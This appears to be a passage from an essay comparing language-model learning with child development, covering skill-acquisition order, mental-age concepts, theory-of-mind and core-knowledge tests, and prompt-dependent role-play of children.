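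The scoring rule doesn't account for every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size and found that, on certain tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a particular value. According to a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported jumps. It cites several studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures or in a model's internal states during a single training run.

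A single training run gives more direct evidence about stages than a comparison of small and large finished models, which doesn't follow any one learner through time. The formation of induction heads is evidence of this kind, because researchers observe it during training. They measure the benefit from context as a difference between two losses, so the result doesn't depend on a pass mark.

Averages can also hide real jumps. If a model learns a thousand skills suddenly, but each at a different moment, its average loss will fall smoothly. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra, who found that such breakthroughs are frequent but that the overall loss obscures them. Siegler's average solution times similarly hid the variety of children's methods. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against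 sudden learning. But a thousand separate jumps would not be a stage in Piaget's sense, because he required many tasks to change together.

### The Implicit Curriculum study

Liu, Sun and colleagues also ran the largest test of whether different models learn skills in the same order. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that models learn skills in a reliable order even though nobody sets that order. They wrote 91 short tasks, of which 53 were simple, such as copying a string of letters, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple operations, such as giving the "-ing" form of "run" in capital letters.

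Researchers gave a set of tasks to checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, taken roughly every 20 billion training tokens. A task's emergence point was the first checkpoint at which the model got more than 80 per cent of the answers right. Copying emerged early, followed by changes of case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally harder or combined tasks.

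To compare two models, they used the rank correlation

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $d_i$ is the difference between task $i$'s positions in the two orders. (The formula needs a correction when tasks tie.) Identical orders give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With five tasks, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9. The average over 45 pairs of models was 0.81, and the values ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

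The method description lists nine models, which make $9 \times 8/2 = 36$ pairs, but the correlation table includes a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, which brings the total to 45. Without it the average would be 0.82, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the result.

The choice of threshold matters. A separate check on 36 pairs compared fixed thresholds with relative ones, which depend on each model's best score.

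| A task has emerged when the model first reaches | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 |
| 80% accuracy, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| Half of its own best score | 0.53 |
| 80% of its own best score | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues argue that the fixed thresholds are more meaningful because each marks the point at which the necessary computation starts to work, while a relative threshold has the flaw that Evanson and colleagues suspected in their own second criterion.

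However, fixed thresholds can also exaggerate the agreement. Liu and colleagues placed all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end of its order, and most tasks that involved spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout. If two models failed the same 20 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 71 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still average about 0.52, because they would agree on which tasks come last. Most of the reported values are well above that, so the models probably share an order among the tasks they learn, but part of the 0.81 may only reflect which tasks are too hard for all of them. Calculating the correlation for just the tasks that both models learned would settle this.

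The study also tested whether combined tasks emerge after their parts. The combined task emerged no earlier than either part in 54 of 76 cases (71 per cent), earlier than one part in 19, and earlier than both in three. If the order were random, the combined task would come last a third of the time, so 71 per cent is well above chance. But the comparison counts ties as successes, and ties are likely when checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart. The other 22 cases show that a model can pass a test of a combination before it passes tests of all the parts. Piaget's requirement that each step build on the last therefore holds only as a tendency in these tasks.

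Liu and colleagues also predicted when a model would learn a combined task without testing it on that task during training. They used the learning curves of tasks that produced similar internal activity in the model. The predictions accounted for roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in most models. When the researchers used only the curves of simple tasks, the average error rose in every model. This suggests that combining operations is partly a separate skill.

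### Would children follow the models' order?

Agreement among models is not yet evidence that they learn in the same order as children. The models in the Implicit Curriculum study are all transformers trained to predict the next token of largely similar text. They did differ in size and data mixture, and two models from the same developer, one trained on much more code than the other, had a correlation of 0.87, so the order is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But a child differs from these models in far more ways than they differ from one another. As with the 48 copies of GPT-2, the models' agreement gives only one order to compare with a child's.

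Nobody gave the 91 tasks to children, and many have no counterpart in childhood. Where a rough comparison is possible, it doesn't suggest that children and models learn skills in the same order. The models could change letters from lower to upper case before they could form plurals or "-ing" forms, but most English-speaking children say "dogs" and "running" years before they can write capital letters. The order presumably differs mainly because children learn to speak first and the models learn only from text, so it depends heavily on the form of the input.

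School mathematics offers a closer comparison. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) presents generated problems for 44 skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, in the Common Core, a curriculum that most American states use. A later version of the work found that a language model learned the skills in an order that correlated with the curriculum's, even though the model's training data were in random order.

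But a curriculum is an order that adults chose, partly because some skills require others. A learner can hardly solve pairs of equations before it can add, so we should expect much of the match from any learner. The match is also imperfect. On average, the 23 finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested solved 78 per cent of the sixth-year problems but only 59 per cent of the fifth-year ones. The researchers left out skills that call for explanations or visual reasoning, where children and text models might differ more.

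Two experiments tested whether changing the order of the training data changes the order in which a model learns. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026), a model learned to count up to ten objects. It mastered small numbers before large ones, as children do, whether each pass through the data ran from one to ten, from ten to one or in random order. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained language models on text in several orders, including one based on the ages at which children acquire words. These models went through the same sequence of phases as those trained on shuffled text.

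These results suggest that the sequence comes from the task, the learner or both, rather than from the schedule of lessons. For counting, the task alone may explain the sequence, since nobody can count seven objects without counting past three. Children and the robot's model would then learn in the same order because counting requires it.

The theory of Saxe and colleagues allows a stricter test because it predicts that a network learns stronger patterns first, however broad or narrow they are. Researchers could invent two sets of creatures, one in which broad groups account for most of the differences between the creatures and one in which narrow groups do. Within each set, all the creatures and their names would be equally common. A deep network should learn the broad groups first in the first set and the narrow groups first in the second. If young children also reversed their order, and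 made the same temporary mistakes as the network, the likeness would be hard to explain by frequency or by one skill requiring another. If children learned the broad groups first in both sets, their order would have to come from something the network lacks.

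## Can a model be given a mental age?

In 1908 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test that expressed a child's performance as an age. They had tried short tasks on children aged 3 to 13, and assigned a task to an age group if about three quarters of the group passed it. A child who could do the tasks for ten-year-olds but not those for eleven-year-olds had a mental age of ten, whatever the child's actual age. Binet and Simon used the result to find pupils who needed extra help, and treated a mental age two years below the child's actual age as a warning sign.

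A single number was informative because children's abilities tend to rise together. If a six-year-old does as well as a typical eight-year-old on one set of tasks, the child will probably do well on others too. A mental age is therefore a prediction about tasks the child hasn't tried. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any twelve-year-old, but a mental age based on that skill would wrongly predict its other abilities.

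The concept had problems even for children. In 1926 Thurstone pointed out in *The Mental Age Concept* that psychologists were using two definitions. A mental age of ten could mean the average score of ten-year-olds, or it could mean the score at which the children who achieve it are ten on average. The two agree only if age and score are perfectly correlated. Suppose a score is typical of children aged $x$, the children who took the test have an average age of $m$, and the correlation between age and score is $r$. If both relationships are straight lines, the average age of the children with that score is

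$$x' = m + r^2(x - m)$$

If $m$ is 8 and $r$ is 0.8, a score typical of ten-year-olds gives a mental age of 10 under the first definition and about 9.3 under the second. Someone who starts from a model's score and asks what age it suggests is using the second definition, so their answer depends partly on who took the test.

A bigger problem is that average scores stop rising in the late teens. The same score is typical of people aged 16 and 40, so nobody can have a mental age above the late teens, and a model that does better than the average adult has no mental age. Thurstone wanted psychologists to report a child's rank among children of the same age instead. A model has no age group, but a researcher could still say that it beats 70 per cent of ten-year-olds on a particular test.

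### False-belief tests

The best-known claims about a model's age concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a false-belief test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child has to say where the character will look for it. Most children can answer correctly by about four and a half.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like this to language models. According to Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski at first concluded that the best models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, performed like nine-year-olds. In the version of his study published in 2024, the stronger GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, a result that *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes as comparable to that of six-year-olds.

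The models had improved in the meantime, so the drop of three years must have come from the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, to prevent models from relying on memorised examples. Kosinski also counted a task as solved only if the model got closely matched stories right, including some in which the character's belief was true. Max van Duijn and colleagues found in 2023 that some models outperformed children aged 7 to 10 on harder tests of the same ability. Models of roughly the same period could therefore be given a mental age of six, nine or over ten.

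Ullman showed how fragile the early successes were. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe it contained chocolate. Ullman changed the story so that "chocolate" was no longer a sensible answer.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
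| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In the version with the transparent bag, Ullman also asked what Sam loves eating. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, but an accidental extra space in the story changed its answer to chocolate.

Kosinski argued that anyone who trusts these tests for children should also accept the models' results. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for people and not for machines, because a judgement about someone's mind also depends on what kind of process is likely producing the answers. He thought failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine can answer a hundred small multiplication problems but not 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers. However, Ullman didn't give the altered stories to children. He relied on earlier research showing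 that young children understand, for example, what someone can see in an open container.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models have done well on more demanding tests. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people aged 18 to 36 play two games against a computer program. One was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the program's strategy ranged from not anticipating the player to anticipating the player's predictions. GPT-5, released in August 2025, adapted to each strategy and did better than the people. It earned about as much as the people in the other game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect.

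These results would give GPT-5 an adult's mental age, but the conditions favoured the model. People had three or four seconds for each choice and had to remember the earlier rounds, while the models received a written record of them. The instructions also greatly affected scores. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points in the employee game, far less than people did. When Sohail and colleagues told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it earned 27.8, which matched people's scores.

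### Tests of what infants know

Developmental psychologists believe that infants understand some basic facts about objects before they can talk, such as that a hidden object still exists (object permanence). Some psychologists call this early understanding core knowledge. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025), Yijiang Li and colleagues tested 230 models that process both images and text on 12 abilities, including object permanence, conservation (as in Piaget's problem with the water glasses) and mechanical reasoning.

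The models were consistently worse at abilities that children acquire early than at those they acquire late. Larger models did better on the later abilities, but size helped much less with the early ones, and sometimes not at all. Li and colleagues also altered some problems so that they looked familiar but had a different answer. In a conservation problem, for instance, a researcher could secretly pour away some of the water, so that the amounts really differ. Larger models were no closer to real understanding by this measure, and seemed to rely on recognising the standard problem, much as GPT-3.5 had with Sam's bag.

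In children, later abilities are thought to depend on earlier ones. If that were true of models, the models that did well on early abilities should also do well on later ones, but Li and colleagues found only weak correlations. This is fairly good evidence against dependence, because bigger models tend to be better at most things, which should produce some correlation even between unrelated abilities. A likely explanation is that a model can learn about levers and pulleys from text without having watched a ball roll behind a sofa.

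The comparison with infants is loose. Psychologists infer what infants know largely from where they look and for how long, whereas the models answered questions about pictures. A model might fail a question about a hidden object because it misperceived the picture rather than because it lacks object permanence. Training a model on an early ability and checking whether a later one improves would test more directly whether the later ability depends on the earlier one.

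### Humanity's First Exam

The best models of late 2026 have a similarly uneven profile. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If a model got a question right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four of its answers picked at random are all correct is

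$$\binom{c}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A single mistake in six attempts lowers the result for a question from 1 to one third. The score for a family is the product of the results for its four questions, so a model must be right almost every time to score well. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 86 per cent on this stricter measure.

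Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision. Another 8 per cent of the wrong answers came from models that solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

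No single age fits this profile, because a scale like Binet and Simon's works only if tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, so that a child who can do the tasks for ten-year-olds can nearly always do those for six-year-olds. Kelly and colleagues found that the order for models was close to the reverse of the order for people. People scored 76 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions and 84 per cent on visual ones, while the models scored 98 and 83 per cent. Averaging wouldn't help, since an average of expert mathematics and unreliable counting can't be used to predict performance in either.

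Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so their results exaggerate how often models fail at simple things. They also compared people and models on different sets of questions. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with tasks based on child development. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people, also revealed consistent weaknesses in models.

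It is less clear that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one question from each family, once each, and 90.8 per cent of the answers were correct. If people made mistakes at random at that rate, they would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher because mistakes cluster on harder questions. But nobody can say whether it would exceed the models' 86 per cent without testing people repeatedly.

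### Models that play children

A model can also seem to be a certain age because someone has asked it to act that age. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one scenario, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look for it.

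When GPT-4 played children of different ages, the older characters generally gave more correct answers, but even as a one-year-old it was often right about Maxi. One simulated infant answered "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like a baby but is correct, since Maxi falsely believes the chocolate is in the cupboard. In another conversation, GPT-4 gave the correct answer, the cupboard, as an example of a two-year-old's mistake.

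Kendiukhov treats this experiment as evidence about how models develop and points to a "growth spurt" in the complexity of the characters' language between ages one and two. But only the prompt changed, so the spurt reflects what the finished models had already learned about how children of different ages talk. Asking successive checkpoints to play the same children would show when a model learns to imitate them. Convincing baby talk might well appear late in training, after the model has mastered adult prose, because adults wrote most of its training text.

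The experiment also shows why a test score depends on the prompt as well as the model. Milička and colleagues argue that every such test measures the character that the prompt sets up. If the same model can answer like a two-year-old under one prompt and a six-year-old under another, neither age is the model's mental age.

### Using the tests without the age

Tests designed for children are still useful for studying models because psychologists developed many of them to isolate a single ability. Shah and colleagues point out that some experimental conditions matter more than others because they distinguish between competing explanations. A model can match people well on average and still fail in those conditions. For example, the transparent-bag version of the story about Sam can show whether a model is reasoning about what she knows or just repeating the label, which the original version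 can't.

Researchers also have to make sure that a test still measures the same ability after they adapt it for a model. Shah and colleagues discuss work by Taylor Webb and colleagues, who converted Raven's matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles, into grids of digits. Models did about as well as people on these. The digits arguably preserve the logic of the puzzles, but they remove the need to interpret a picture, the step where recent models make most of their mistakes on easy questions. If a model were given both versions and solved only the digits, the problem would probably be its perception rather than its reasoning.
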